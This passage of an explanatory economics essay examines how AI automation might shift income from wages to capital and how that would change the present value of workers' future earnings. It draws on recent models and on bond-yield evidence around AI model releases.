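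Lustig and colleagues find that a claim to all future wages is worth 93 times one year's wages, while shares are worth only 26 times one year's dividends, mainly because shares carry more risk. At those multiples, the $53 of wages is worth $4,929 and the $27 for owners is worth $702, so human wealth is about 88% of the total. This calculation ignores taxes on output and treats all capital as though it were shares, so the exact figure means little.

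The labour share of a whole economy does not fall until wages are actually lost, as with the household that expected to lose its work. Suppose people in the example economy learn that AI will capture half of all wages, starting in ten years. If total output and interest rates do not change, human wealth falls at once from 1,750 to about 1,150 and the labour-claim share drops from 78% to 51%, but the labour share stays at 70% for the next ten years.

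## How automation changes the wages people can expect

That example simply assumed that AI would capture half of all wages. Whether AI captures wages at all depends on whether its work replaces human work or makes human work more valuable. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, set out a production model that allows for both. Output comes from physical capital, K, which includes robots and computers as well as buildings and tools, and from cognitive work, S, the thinking needed to operate it. People supply an amount L of cognitive work and AI supplies an amount M. In slightly changed notation, they combine as

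S = [βL^ω + (1 − β)M^ω]^(1/ω).

Here β is the weight on human work, and ω measures how easily AI can replace people. If ω is negative, production requires both human and AI work, just as driving requires both a driver and a car. If ω is above 0, AI can do all the essential work alone. When ω is 1, its maximum, a unit of AI work always replaces the same amount of human work.

If each input earns what it adds to output, people receive this fraction of all pay for cognitive work:

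1 / (1 + ((1 − β)/β) × (M/L)^ω).

Growiec and colleagues assume that AI work grows faster than human work, so M/L keeps rising. If β = ½ and there are 100 units of AI work for every unit of human work, people receive 99% of the pay when ω = −1 and 9% when ω = ½. With ω = ½, their share falls to 1% if AI work grows another hundredfold relative to human work.

When AI is only a tool, people eventually earn nearly all the income from cognitive work, because AI becomes so plentiful that its price is low. Physical capital keeps a stable share of income, since machines and the work of operating them remain equally necessary.

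The long-run result is the same if AI fully automates some essential tasks but not others. Suppose a product needs one hour of human work and one hour of AI work, each costing $50. If the price of the AI work falls to $1, the human share of the cost rises from 50% to 98%. Spending shifts towards whatever remains hard to automate, which economists call Baumol's cost disease.

Once AI can do every essential task, human work no longer limits output and its share of income goes to zero. Growiec and colleagues expect physical capital to become the new bottleneck and eventually receive all income. For capital to receive all income, AI work must become ever more plentiful relative to the machines it runs. If both grew at the same rate, AI software would keep part of the income, but the share going to human work would still fall to zero.

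The table shows the long-run limits, assuming that physical capital receives 30% of income as long as production needs people.

| | Physical capital | Human work | AI work |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is a tool | 30% | 70% | 0% |
| AI automates some essential tasks | 30% | 70% | 0% |
| AI automates all essential tasks | 100% | 0% | 0% |

People alive today also have to live through the transition. In Growiec and colleagues' scenarios, AI's share of income rises before it falls, and the rise may last longer if AI takes over some tasks completely. The example economy has wages of 70, a discount rate of 6% and growth of 2%. Suppose AI takes half of all wages there for 20 years, after which wages return to their old path. Human wealth falls from 1,750 to about 1,270. The part belonging to living workers falls proportionally more, from 1,167 to about 760, because many of them will have left work before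 wages recover.

A full recovery may also require new kinds of work. In the simulations in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), the labour share settles at about 40% if automation creates no new tasks for people and at about 60% if new tasks balance the automated ones. The inputs are illustrative, so the gap between the two figures is more informative than either one.

### What a replaceable worker earns

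Wages can stay above zero even if labour's share of income falls to zero. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) studies an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can do all economically valuable work if it has enough computing power. In this economy, computing power is finite at any moment but grows without limit.

Suppose AI needs 25 units of compute to do an hour of an accountant's work, and a unit costs $2. No employer will pay the accountant more than $50 an hour. If the wage were lower, employers would hire accountants and use the compute elsewhere, which would push the wage back up. In Restrepo's notation, the wage converges to

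wage = A × CEU,

where A is the output that one more unit of compute produces, and CEU is the compute needed to replace the worker in the most compute-intensive task that worker can do.

Total output becomes A times the sum of all compute and all workers' compute equivalents. Once compute is plentiful, doubling it nearly doubles output, but the accountant still earns $50. The labour share cannot exceed workers' share of that sum.

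Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations per second and that the world's computers can perform about 10^21, so eight billion brains together have far more computing power than all the machines. For people's share of the combined total to fall to 1%, machine computing power would have to grow between 8 million and 800 million times. That would take 23 to 30 years if it doubled every year. The calculation is very rough, because AI may need far more or far less computing power than a brain to do the same job.

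Some jobs may stay human because the economy can grow without more of them. Restrepo's examples include hospitality and crafts. Wages in these jobs are still limited, because employers would automate the work if it paid more than the cost of the compute needed to do it.

Restrepo also proves that total wages end up at least as high as before AGI. Otherwise, a group of workers could set up a zone without AI, produce as they used to and earn their old pay. The proof assumes that work needs nothing scarce except people and compute. A zone that needed land or energy would have to outbid the AI economy for them.

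Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, reach a much more pessimistic result than Restrepo, with wages collapsing at full automation. Much of the difference comes from what each model assumes about existing machines. Restrepo's starting economy has no compute or other capital, so workers receive everything it produces. In Korinek and Suh's model, people begin with machines that can do only some tasks. Once the machines can do every task, a workers' zone would have to pay as much to rent them as they could earn elsewhere. The argument for the zone then guarantees only that wages plus the rent on the old machines do not fall. In the example economy, if that rent rose from 30 to 60, wages could drop from 70 to 40. Real workers do use machines that belong to others, so Restrepo's guarantee protects their wages less than it appears to.

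Even where the guarantee holds, it covers workers as a group, not each worker. Restrepo finds that if compute is the limiting factor, total wages rise throughout the transition, though pay for some skills falls for a time. If the limiting factor is progress in algorithms, a skill's wage drops suddenly when AI learns the last task that only people with that skill could do. Until then, those workers may earn unusually high pay because everyone else's work has already been automated. An accountant's rising salary could therefore be a poor guide to their earnings over the rest of their career.

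Human wealth also depends on wage growth. If wages in the example economy stayed at 70 forever instead of growing by 2% a year, human wealth would be a third lower, even though nobody's pay had fallen. In an extension of Restrepo's model, AI also does scientific research, which improves technology and makes every unit of compute more productive. The same wage formula then implies that pay keeps growing, but output grows faster than pay, so the labour share still goes to zero.

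### When a smaller share means higher pay

The average wage is the labour share multiplied by output per worker. If automation cuts the share from 70% to 50% but doubles output, wages in the example economy rise from 70 to 100. If growth and interest rates stay the same, human wealth rises from 1,750 to 2,500.

In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) prove that in a competitive economy where doubling all inputs doubles output, the labour share that maximises wages depends only on capital per worker. When workers have plenty of capital, more capital-intensive production can increase output enough to raise wages even though labour's share falls. They argue that rich countries have enough capital per worker for this to happen.

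Autor and Kausik estimate that the labour share is above the level that would maximise wages in the United States and 11 other industrialised countries. For the United States, a 1% fall in the share, say from 60% to 59.4%, raises the average wage by about 2.4%. They attribute about 16% of US real wage growth between 1954 and 2019 to the falling labour share.

The direction of this effect is more believable than its size. In Autor and Kausik's formula, the effect depends on the logarithm of capital per hour worked, so the result appears to depend partly on the units used to measure capital. The theory also assumes that technology or investment caused the labour share to fall. Autor and Kausik expect wages to drop if the share falls because companies have gained market power, and a few dominant AI suppliers might well have such power.

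*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) gives separate conditions for AI to lower the labour share of output and the wage. Both depend on the elasticity of substitution between human work and AI, which measures how readily employers switch from one to the other when relative prices change. More AI lowers the labour share if the elasticity is above 1, but lowers the wage only if it is above 1/α, where α is physical capital's share of income. With α at about one third, more AI raises wages while lowering the labour share for any elasticity between 1 and 3. In the paper's baseline, which falls in that range, 10% more AI lowers the labour share by about 1%, from 53% to 52.5% of output, and the same formulas imply that it raises the wage by about 0.3%.

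An average wage can also hide losses, because it leaves out people who no longer have a job. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) shows that as an economy nears full automation, total labour income can shrink while average pay in the remaining jobs stays the same or rises. If AI takes 40 of every 100 equally paid jobs and pay in the other 60 rises by 10%, total wages fall by 34%. Any estimate of the value of a person's future wages therefore has to account for the chance that they will earn none.

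### Can the labour share fall to zero?

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel argue that labour's share of income will approach zero once AI and robots can do everything people can do. They say this has not happened yet because capital still needs people to use it. When there are more hammers than hands to use them, an extra hammer adds little and an extra pair of hands adds a lot. Investment therefore lowers the return on capital and raises wages, which has kept capital's share of income in developed countries between 20% and 40%.

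Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which finds that capital has not been a good substitute for labour in the US economy. They expect AI to change this. Robots that can work without human workers would stay useful as their numbers grow, and their owners would collect almost all income.

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) accepts that capital's share of income could rise a great deal if machines can more easily replace workers, but doubts that it would reach 100%. If people keep any advantage over machines, the share can reach 100% only if capital grows without limit relative to labour. Investors will fund that growth only if the return on one more machine always covers wear and obsolescence and compensates them for waiting. If land, energy or any other constraint pushes returns below that level, investment stops adding to the capital stock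 and labour keeps part of the income.

Rapid progress makes this harder, because new machines reduce the value of old ones. Albrecht suggests that advanced AI hardware could lose 30% of its value a year. If savers also want a 3% annual return for waiting, capital has to earn 33% a year indefinitely. Capital's share of income might then settle at 70% or 80%.

This is a good objection to a labour share of exactly zero, but it is less reassuring for workers than it seems. Hardware becomes obsolete quickly when newer hardware does the same work more cheaply, and workers who do that work must compete with the lower price too. Even a fall in the labour share from 70% to 20% would eliminate most human wealth unless output grew several times over.

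In Restrepo's model, labour would still have value even if machines could replace it perfectly, because an hour of human work would save costly compute. Albrecht's claim that labour would then become worthless therefore does not follow.

Wages depend on how fast automation proceeds as well as where it ends. In Korinek and Suh's model, production consists of many small tasks, all of them needed. Suppose there are enough machines to do the work of three people for every worker. If machines can do half the tasks, each automated task gets three times as much work as each human task, so people are scarce and well paid. As machines become able to do more tasks, the same stock of machines is spread over more of them, while workers are concentrated in the tasks that remain. At 75% automation, machines and people are equally scarce. Beyond that point, some workers have to compete with machines and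 earn only what it would cost to have a machine do the same work.

Wages can therefore collapse while a quarter of all tasks still need people. Investment in machines raises the share of tasks that can be automated before this happens. If there are enough machines to do the work of nine people for every worker, that share rises to 90%. Korinek and Suh describe this as a race between automation and capital accumulation. In their simulations, wages rise indefinitely when automation continues at roughly its historical pace. When AI automates everything within 20 years, or within five, output grows about ten times faster than at the historical pace, but wages collapse. In another simulation, many tasks are automated quickly and the difficult ones take much longer. Wages then collapse at first and recover as capital catches up.

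Bond and Kremens (2023), in *Income and inequality under asymptotically full automation*, turn the race into a formula. A fixed fraction θ of the remaining human tasks becomes automated each year, so automation approaches 100% without ever reaching it. The labour share stays above zero if

θ < (1 − σ)(A − δ − ρ).

σ measures how easily one task's output can replace another's, ρ is the rate of time preference, and A − δ is the return that capital would earn, after wear and holding costs, if it needed no workers. If σ is 0.5, A − δ is 12% and ρ is 4%, the limit is 4% of the remaining tasks a year. Automation faster than this drives the labour share to zero, although workers' consumption keeps growing.

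Bond and Kremens' first calibration suggested that US automation was too slow to cross the limit. That result now looks outdated. It relied on a 2024 forecast of AI's effects over ten years, whereas Growiec and colleagues cite evidence that the length of tasks AI can reliably perform doubles every seven months.

The race might also end early for lack of money. Workers' savings finance part of investment, so automation that destroys wages could reduce its own funding. Edhan and Hellman work out when this stops being a constraint, a point they call "breakaway". At that point, savings from capital and AI income alone cover the cost of further automation, so lost wages need not halt it. An economy can move closer to breakaway even if the latest automation lowers output, provided that enough income shifts to the owners of capital and AI.

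### Goods that need a human maker

Even perfect robots could not replace people in work that customers value because a person does it. Philip Trammell considers this objection to his own argument in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). He starts with a consumer whose satisfaction from machine-made goods, K, and human services, L, is

u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L)).

The consumer can live very well without human services, which add at most 1 to a total of 11. Suppose L stays at 1 while machines increase K, and prices reflect what one more unit of each is worth to the consumer. Human services then account for 9% of spending when K is 1, 52% when K is 5, and 99% when K is 10. At that point an extra machine-made good is worth almost nothing, so people spend nearly everything on each other's work.

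Alex Imas, who directs AGI economics at Google DeepMind, told Patel that such work need not be limited to performers. If AI handles a doctor's paperwork and diagnosis, patients may still pay more for a person to deliver the news and support them. In one experiment, Imas and colleagues asked people to bid real money for an art print. They bid much more for a unique print if a person had made it. When they heard that there would be 500 copies, they bid much less for the human-made print but the same amount for the AI print. The experiment suggests that people do prefer human work, but that the preference weakens when the work is mass-produced.

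Trammell's main reply is that machines will also make things nobody has thought of yet. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have predicted that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts, and spend all their extra income on singers. Instead, people invented cars and smartphones, and singers still receive a negligible share of spending. In the United States today, arts, entertainment and recreation make up 1.1% of GDP, and wages in that sector make up less than 0.6%.

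Human services also take up the customer's time. If machines offer far better entertainment, people give up more by spending an evening at a human concert, and they might decline even a free ticket. They could also spend their money on other goods, such as natural beaches, or weapons and legal services that are useful mainly to people who have more of them than their rivals. Restrepo goes further and assumes that enough compute can make up for any missing human touch, giving the example of an AI therapist that is as skilled as the world's best and always available.

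Nobody has measured how strong the preference for human work would be in such an economy, and Imas stresses that the consumer demand data needed to measure it do not exist. Trammell expects the preference to slow the fall in the labour share but not stop it. The history of new products makes that a reasonable guess, though all those products appeared when human work was still needed to make them.

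A high labour share might not help most families, because, as Trammell notes, it could consist largely of payments to a few star entertainers. Korinek and Suh consider a scenario in which society reserves some jobs, such as judge or priest, for people. Enough of these "nostalgic jobs" could keep wages growing after full automation becomes technically possible.

### A 5% yearly chance of capture

People do not know which of these outcomes to expect, but even a small yearly chance of capture changes what their future wages are worth today. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that all wages in the example economy pass permanently to the owners of AI, while total output, growth and interest rates stay the same.

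The probability that workers still receive their wages is 61% after ten years, 37% after 20 and 14% after 40. Like the chance of death, this risk adds its yearly rate, here 5 percentage points, to the discount rate on wages. Human wealth is therefore

70 / (0.06 + 0.05 − 0.02) ≈ 778,

compared with 1,750 before the risk appeared. No wage has fallen yet. Total wealth is still 2,250, because the same consumption will take place whoever pays for it. The missing 972 is now part of financial wealth, which rises from 500 to 1,472 as investors pay for AI companies' chance of collecting the wages. The labour-claim share drops from 78% to 35%, while the labour share stays at 70%.

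| Yearly chance of capture | Human wealth | Part held by living workers | Labour-claim share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,750 | 1,167 | 78% |
| 1% | 1,400 | 1,000 | 62% |
| 2% | 1,167 | 875 | 52% |
| 5% | 778 | 636 | 35% |
| 10% | 500 | 438 | 22% |

At a 5% chance, living workers lose 45% of their human wealth and future workers lose 76%, because future workers' wages come later and there is more time for them to be lost. These losses are market values, and workers who own no AI shares would probably value their own loss at more than this.

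The result depends heavily on the assumption that AI captures all wages when it arrives. If it took only half, human wealth would be about 1,264. If AI's arrival stopped wages from growing, as in Restrepo's basic model, human wealth would be about 1,426, a loss of 19% instead of the 56% lost when AI captures all wages. In that last case the labour share still falls towards zero as output grows, so we can't infer much about the loss of human wealth from a forecast that the labour share will vanish.

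### Has AI already affected earnings?

The evidence so far is mixed. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, Edlich and Slok (2026) of the investment firm Apollo compared 321 US occupations between 2015 and 2025, using records of how people use Anthropic's Claude. They report a 6.7% decline in real wage growth after 2023 in occupations with high AI use, and no detectable effect on employment. The lowest-paid quarter of workers saw a 10.7% decline, while top earners saw no significant change. They estimate the total loss at $28 billion or more a year across 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each.

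Only 11 occupations counted as highly exposed to AI, according to 凤凰网's *AI暂时还没抢走你的工作，但已经在冲击你的钱包* (2026), a Chinese summary of a CNBC report. The economist Ben Zipperer considers the sample too small to be convincing. He adds that if AI makes software cheaper, companies may spend the savings on other workers, whose rising pay would make the exposed jobs look worse by comparison. Technology companies also hired too many people after the pandemic, which makes it hard to tell whether their later cuts were due to AI. Daron Acemoglu of MIT sees no convincing evidence yet that AI has markedly affected wages in any industry or group, but thinks evidence that it affects entry-level jobs is growing. US real pay fell by 0.4% in the year to June 2026, but faster inflation and a shift towards lower-paid industries could explain that without AI.

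*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) found much larger changes in employment than in pay, using data up to September 2025 from ADP, the largest US payroll software provider. Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI fell by 16% relative to less exposed occupations, while employment of experienced workers held steady. The losses were concentrated in occupations where AI automates work instead of assisting with it. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also examined the earnings of new hires, but those figures are imprecise and cover only people who found stable work.

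Apollo's study finds lower pay growth without job losses, and the ADP study finds the reverse. Both could be right, because they cover different groups and define exposure differently. But a young person who cannot find a first job loses human wealth even if pay does not change for anyone employed.

Knowing that a job is exposed to a technology is not enough to predict whether its wages will rise or fall. David Autor and Neil Thompson compared two office jobs that computers changed over 40 years. Employment of accounting clerks fell by 32% but their pay rose by 39%, while employment of inventory clerks rose by 175% and their pay fell by 13%. Autor's explanation is that pay falls when technology takes over the expert part of a job, because more people can then compete for the work, and rises when it takes over the part that anyone could do, because fewer people can.

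Even if Apollo's estimate is right, the measured loss is small next to the value of all future wages. If the loss of $28 billion a year continued forever and grew with wages, it would be worth $1.4 trillion at the 4% discount rate and 2% growth that Mallatt used, or about 0.4% of the $355 trillion of US human wealth. By comparison, a 1% yearly chance of full capture removes 20% of human wealth in the example economy.

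## How faster growth changes interest rates and asset values

All these calculations held growth at 2% and the discount rate at 6%. AI that can do most human work would probably make the economy grow faster, and faster growth would normally raise the rate at which markets discount future wages.

### Why growth raises interest rates

People who expect to be much richer in ten years have good reason to borrow now and little reason to save. They cannot all borrow from each other, so the interest rate rises until enough of them prefer to delay spending.

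Logarithmic utility, a common assumption about preferences, turns this into a simple formula. An extra dollar is worth 1/c to a person who consumes c, so it matters half as much to someone who consumes twice as much. Let g be the yearly growth of consumption and ρ the rate of time preference. Saving a dollar costs a person 1/c today. Next year it brings 1 + r dollars, each worth 1/(c(1 + g)), and the person divides that benefit by 1 + ρ for having to wait. Saving slightly more or less makes no difference to them when

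1/c = (1 + r) / ((1 + ρ) × c(1 + g)).

It follows that 1 + r = (1 + ρ)(1 + g), which for small rates is very nearly

r = ρ + g.

In the example economy, the immortal family's 4% rate of time preference plus 2% growth gives the interest rate of 6%.

For a wider range of preferences, the formula is r = ρ + ηg, where η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value as people get richer. Logarithmic utility is the case η = 1. At η = 2, each extra point of growth adds two points to the interest rate. Uncertainty about future consumption lowers the interest rate, because people save as a precaution. A risk of extinction raises it, because people have less reason to save if they may not live to spend the money, and a 1% yearly risk adds about one point.

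### An economy that grows by 10% a year

Suppose AI raises the growth of total consumption in the example economy from 2% to 10% a year, while today's consumption stays at 90. The interest rate rises from 6% to 14%. Wages still start at 70 but grow by only 5% a year, since pay can lag output when AI does much of the work. Human wealth is then

70 / (0.14 − 0.05) ≈ 778,

a fall of 56%, although workers earn more in every future year than they would have without AI.

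The table compares this with an economy that keeps growing at 2% while wages shrink by 3% a year.

| | Before AI | Fast growth | Shrinking wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of consumption | 2% | 10% | 2% |
| Growth of wages | 2% | 5% | −3% |
| Interest rate | 6% | 14% | 6% |
| Human wealth | 1,750 | 778 | 778 |
| Financial wealth | 500 | 1,472 | 1,472 |
| Labour-claim share | 78% | 35% | 35% |
| Yearly wages after 20 years | 104 | 186 | 38 |

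The two AI economies have identical accounts of wealth, but after 20 years workers in one earn almost five times as much as workers in the other. With logarithmic utility, faster growth raises consumption growth and the discount rate equally, so total wealth is 90 / 0.04 = 2,250 at any rate of growth. Human wealth is today's wage divided by the sum of ρ and the gap between consumption growth and wage growth, which is five percentage points in both economies.

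A lower present value therefore need not mean a lower standard of living. Human wealth is the price of all future wages, measured in today's goods. At an interest rate of 14%, distant wages buy little today because people expect goods to be plentiful when those wages are paid. Similarly, the price of a bond that pays 30 a year forever falls from 500 to 214, but an owner who never planned to sell still receives the same payments.

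Higher interest rates hurt people who need to borrow. A family that takes out a $300,000 mortgage pays $18,000 a year in interest at 6% and $42,000 at 14%, and its higher wages come later. Workers also fall behind owners. In the fast-growing economy, wages would pay for 78% of all consumption today but only 31% after 20 years.

These values are sensitive to η. The next table repeats the 10% growth example, with the rate of time preference set so that the interest rate before AI is always 6%.

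| | Interest rate | Human wealth | Financial wealth | Total wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| η = 0.8 | 12.4% | 946 | 2,804 | 3,750 |
| η = 1 | 14% | 778 | 1,472 | 2,250 |
| η = 2 | 22% | 412 | 338 | 750 |

At η = 2, financial wealth falls from 500 to 338, even though most of the extra consumption goes to owners. So we cannot tell from a fall or a boom in share prices alone whether investors expect AI to bring very fast growth.

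### Saving to secure a share of AI labour

Maresca's model adds a reason for interest rates to rise before AI arrives. In the model, richer households receive more AI labour, so owning capital brings both ordinary income and a chance of a larger share of the wages that AI captures.

In the example economy, capital is worth 500 and all future wages are worth 1,750. If households receive AI labour in proportion to their capital (λ = 1), one extra unit of capital brings AI labour worth 3.5 units when AI arrives, provided other households do not save more too. With a 2% chance of arrival within the year, this adds roughly seven percentage points to the return on capital. Bonds bring no AI labour in the model, so the lending rate would have to rise from 6% to about 13% for anyone to lend.

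In Maresca's model, every household has the same wealth and beliefs, so they all save more and nobody's share of AI labour grows. Maresca compares this to a prisoner's dilemma because they would all be better off if they could agree to save less.

The simulations use logarithmic utility and a rate of time preference of about 1%. Productivity grows by 1.8% a year until AI arrives and by 30% afterwards. Households' beliefs about the arrival date are based either on the views of the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra or on forecasts from the prediction platform Metaculus, which gave higher odds of an early arrival. The table shows interest rates in the first year, before AI has arrived.

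| | One-year rate, Cotra | 30-year rate, Cotra | One-year rate, Metaculus | 30-year rate, Metaculus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 | 3.1% | 7.2% | 3.1% | 5.7% |
| λ = 1 | 9.9% | 12.2% | 16.3% | 12.5% |
| λ = 2 | 10.5% | 12.9% | 17.7% | 14.1% |
| λ = 4 | 10.9% | 13.3% | 18.5% | 15.4% |

At λ = 0 households have nothing to compete for, so that row shows the effect of expected growth alone. Expected growth raises 30-year rates but barely affects one-year rates, because AI probably won't arrive within the year. Competition raises both rates, and most of the increase comes between λ = 0 and λ = 1. After AI arrives, rates settle at about 35%.

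At a discount rate of 10%, the household's 40 years of wages would be worth about $489,000 instead of $990,000.

The size of the effect is hard to believe, because households in the baseline simulations start by saving about 80% of output. Most real families could not live on a fifth of their income, and few follow AI forecasts. Maresca accepts that this saving rate is extreme and expects limits on borrowing and differences in beliefs to moderate it.

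The model also fixes the total quantity of AI labour, so saving can only change who gets it. In reality, savings pay for data centres, which produce more AI labour and may bring powerful AI sooner. Some of the extra saving would then benefit everyone, and a larger supply of AI labour would reduce the reward for owning a given amount of it.

### Speculative growth

*Speculative Growth and the AI “Bubble”* (Caballero, 2025) models an AI boom that also raises interest rates at first but, if it succeeds, leaves them lower than before. The model combines an unusual pattern in the return on capital with a change in how much capital owners save.

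Investment normally lowers the return on capital, but AI can temporarily prevent this. A haulage company that buys an AI driver with each truck does not run out of drivers, so its hundredth truck earns as much as its tenth. In Caballero's model, owners divide new capital between conventional machines and AI that does workers' tasks, and the two grow in proportion. The return stays level until limits on data, electricity or companies' ability to absorb AI stop this growth, and then it starts to fall again.

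The owners, whom Caballero calls capitalists, value wealth for its own sake, so they save a larger fraction of their income as they get richer. In the long run they accept a return of

ρ / (1 + θW),

where W is their wealth and θ measures how much they value having it. AI shifts income towards them, they save more, and the interest rate falls. The lower rate makes it worthwhile to maintain a larger stock of capital, which makes them richer still.

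Because of this feedback, the economy can settle in either of two long-run states, one with little capital and no AI in use, and one with much more capital and AI use. If θ were zero, owners would require the same return however rich they became, and there would normally be only one long-run state.

Under one set of illustrative numbers from Caballero, the high-capital state has a third more capital, 11% more output and 3.5% higher wages, while workers' share of output falls from 67% to 62% and the interest rate falls from 3.0% to 2.6%. If one discounts wages at these rates, human wealth rises by 23% and the labour-claim share falls only from 84% to 83%, because the lower interest rate nearly offsets workers' smaller share of income.

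Investors with accurate expectations would never move the economy from the low state to the high one, because early in the build-up of capital, owners are not yet rich enough to accept the return that the extra capital would earn. A temporary overestimate of returns can move it there. In Caballero's simulations, investors begin by believing that capital will earn five percentage points a year more than it does. Share prices jump, companies invest heavily and the interest rate rises. The belief fades as the extra profits fail to appear.

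The boom has a lasting effect only if capital passes a threshold, about 11% above its starting level in this example, before the belief fades too far. If investors learn slowly and still expect four extra points after five years, capital passes the threshold and the new capital stays in use even though share prices fall back. If they learn quickly, capital falls short of the threshold, share prices crash, and the capital stock shrinks to its old level.

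Capitalists bear the loss when valuations correct. By then, they have already consumed less to fund the investment and earned less than the interest rate suggests. Their gains during the boom are partly an illusion, because a higher share price does not increase the output they can consume. The boom also temporarily lowers the labour-claim share without changing anyone's pay. Workers' wages never fall below their starting level, even if the boom fails.

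That protection depends on strong assumptions. Workers in the model own no assets and always have jobs. In reality, many workers own AI shares through pension funds, and a crash could cause a recession in which they lose their jobs. Wages also hold up because the model limits the amount of AI that companies can deploy and adds conventional machines alongside it. Without such limits, wages can collapse, as they do in Korinek and Suh's simulations of rapid full automation.

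### Do bond markets expect transformative AI?

If expected growth raises interest rates, bond prices should reflect what investors expect from AI. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), Chow, Halperin and Mazlish apply this reasoning to transformative AI, which could either speed up growth dramatically or cause human extinction. Either prospect would raise long-term real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. In the blog post that preceded the paper, they pointed out that real rates over 30 to 50 years were low, and concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating it.

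A bond yield cannot show whether investors expect faster growth or see a risk of extinction, though the two affect wealth differently. With logarithmic utility, total wealth in the example economy stays at 2,250 if growth speeds up, but falls to 90 / 0.05 = 1,800 if there is a 1% yearly risk of extinction.

Low yields are good evidence that investors are not confident of explosive growth, but weak evidence that they dismiss the possibility. Suppose investors in the example economy were certain that growth would be 2% for ten years and 10% for the next 20. A 30-year bond would yield about 11.3%. If they gave that outcome a 20% chance and otherwise expected growth to stay at 2%, the bond would yield only about 6.6%, compared with 6% without AI. A dollar paid in 30 years is worth five times as much to them if growth stays slow, so the slow scenario largely determines the bond's price.

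Another objection, from Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), is that economic growth is not really one thing. The formula assumes that an extra dollar matters less to people once they are richer. But if growth brings new kinds of goods and not just more of the old ones, people may still value an extra dollar highly, which would give them more reason to save for the future.

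The historical record gives the theory some support. Chow and colleagues compared countries and found that medium-term real rates tend to be higher where people expect faster growth and where growth turns out to be faster. Andrews and Farboodi (2025) report in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* that earlier research mostly found a weak or even negative link, but used shorter-term rates or other measures of inflation.

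In March 2026, interest rates still did not reflect the growth that Silicon Valley expected, a puzzle that Halperin discussed in the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026). Long-term US yields had been rising since late February, but Karoui, of the investment firm PIMCO, attributes this mainly to changing expectations about policy in *AI Financing Needs Do Not Override Cyclical Drivers of Yield*. He thinks that borrowing to build AI infrastructure may affect yields, but only over years.

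### What happens to yields when a new model comes out

Interest rates depend on many things besides AI. Andrews and Farboodi therefore looked at how US government bond yields changed around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields fell by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and were still lower six weeks after the release. Yields on inflation-protected bonds followed the same pattern.

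To check whether this was chance, the researchers repeated the calculation 5,000 times with random dates from the same years. The actual declines were larger than chance would plausibly produce in a window of 15 trading days either side of a release, even after a correction for testing many bonds at once, but not in a window of 30 days either side. Most of the decline began 10 to 15 days before the release, possibly because some outsiders had early access to the models.

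The researchers also separated good news about AI progress from bad, counting a release as good news if Metaculus forecasters moved their predicted date for general AI closer around that time. This happened for 17 of the 30 dates. Yields fell mainly around those 17, while the changes around the other 13 were small enough to be due to chance. This makes an unrelated cause less likely, though 17 events are few. The pattern held when the researchers controlled for economic surprises and market volatility, and its direction did not depend on any one, two or three releases.

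In the simplest model, lower yields mean that investors expect slower growth or a smaller chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or an end to scarcity. With η = 2, the average release would have reduced expected annual growth by about 0.05 percentage points. Over 30 releases, that adds up to 1.5 points, most of the growth in the example economy. Investors are unlikely to have seen AI progress as such bad news, so economists have looked for other explanations.

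*The US government becomes a safer borrower.* Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, suggest that faster growth would improve the government's finances, so investors would accept a lower yield on its debt. Andrews and Farboodi find little sign of this in the price of insurance against a US default, which did not move consistently around the releases. If the safer-borrower explanation is right, the drop in yields is little evidence about the discount rate on wages, and human wealth need not change.

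In Caballero's model, AI enriches people who save a large part of their income, and their saving lowers interest rates in the long run. Caballero reads the drop in yields as a sign of this effect. If expected wages stayed the same, a fall of 0.1 percentage points in the discount rate would raise human wealth in the example economy by about 2.6%.

Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) reproduces the abstract of a later paper by Maresca that reverses the earlier prediction. In the paper, growth rises from 2% to 11%, but the riskless interest rate falls to almost zero and the extra return that investors demand on shares rises from 6% to more than 20%. Andrews and Farboodi explain that this happens because the gains go to people who own risky assets, while those whose demand sets the price of safe bonds may expect to consume less.

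The last two explanations both require owners of capital to gain, so share prices should rise around the releases. Andrews and Farboodi found no consistent change in the S&P 500 or in the shares of the chipmaker Nvidia. The gains may have gone to owners of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, whose shares were not publicly traded at the time.

None of the explanations clearly explains why yields fell on good news but did not rise on bad news. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the bad news was not really bad, since even around the 13 disappointing releases, forecasters on average became slightly more confident that human-level AI would arrive before 2040. Most of that evidence comes from 2022 and 2023, because by late 2023 the forecast was already above 95% and could hardly rise further.

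If bond buyers do expect to lose from AI, the measured value of human wealth can stay the same even as workers' pay falls. Suppose people who live on wages set the interest rate, and they expect their pay and consumption to shrink by 3% a year. With a rate of time preference of 4%, they will lend at 1%. At that rate, wages of 70 that shrink by 3% a year are worth 70 / (0.01 + 0.03) = 1,750, exactly as much as before AI, even though they fall by almost half in 20 years. This result requires something to stop rich shareholders from borrowing heavily at 1% and pushing the rate back up, such as limits on credit or the risk they already carry.

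## When AI agents keep and spend what they earn

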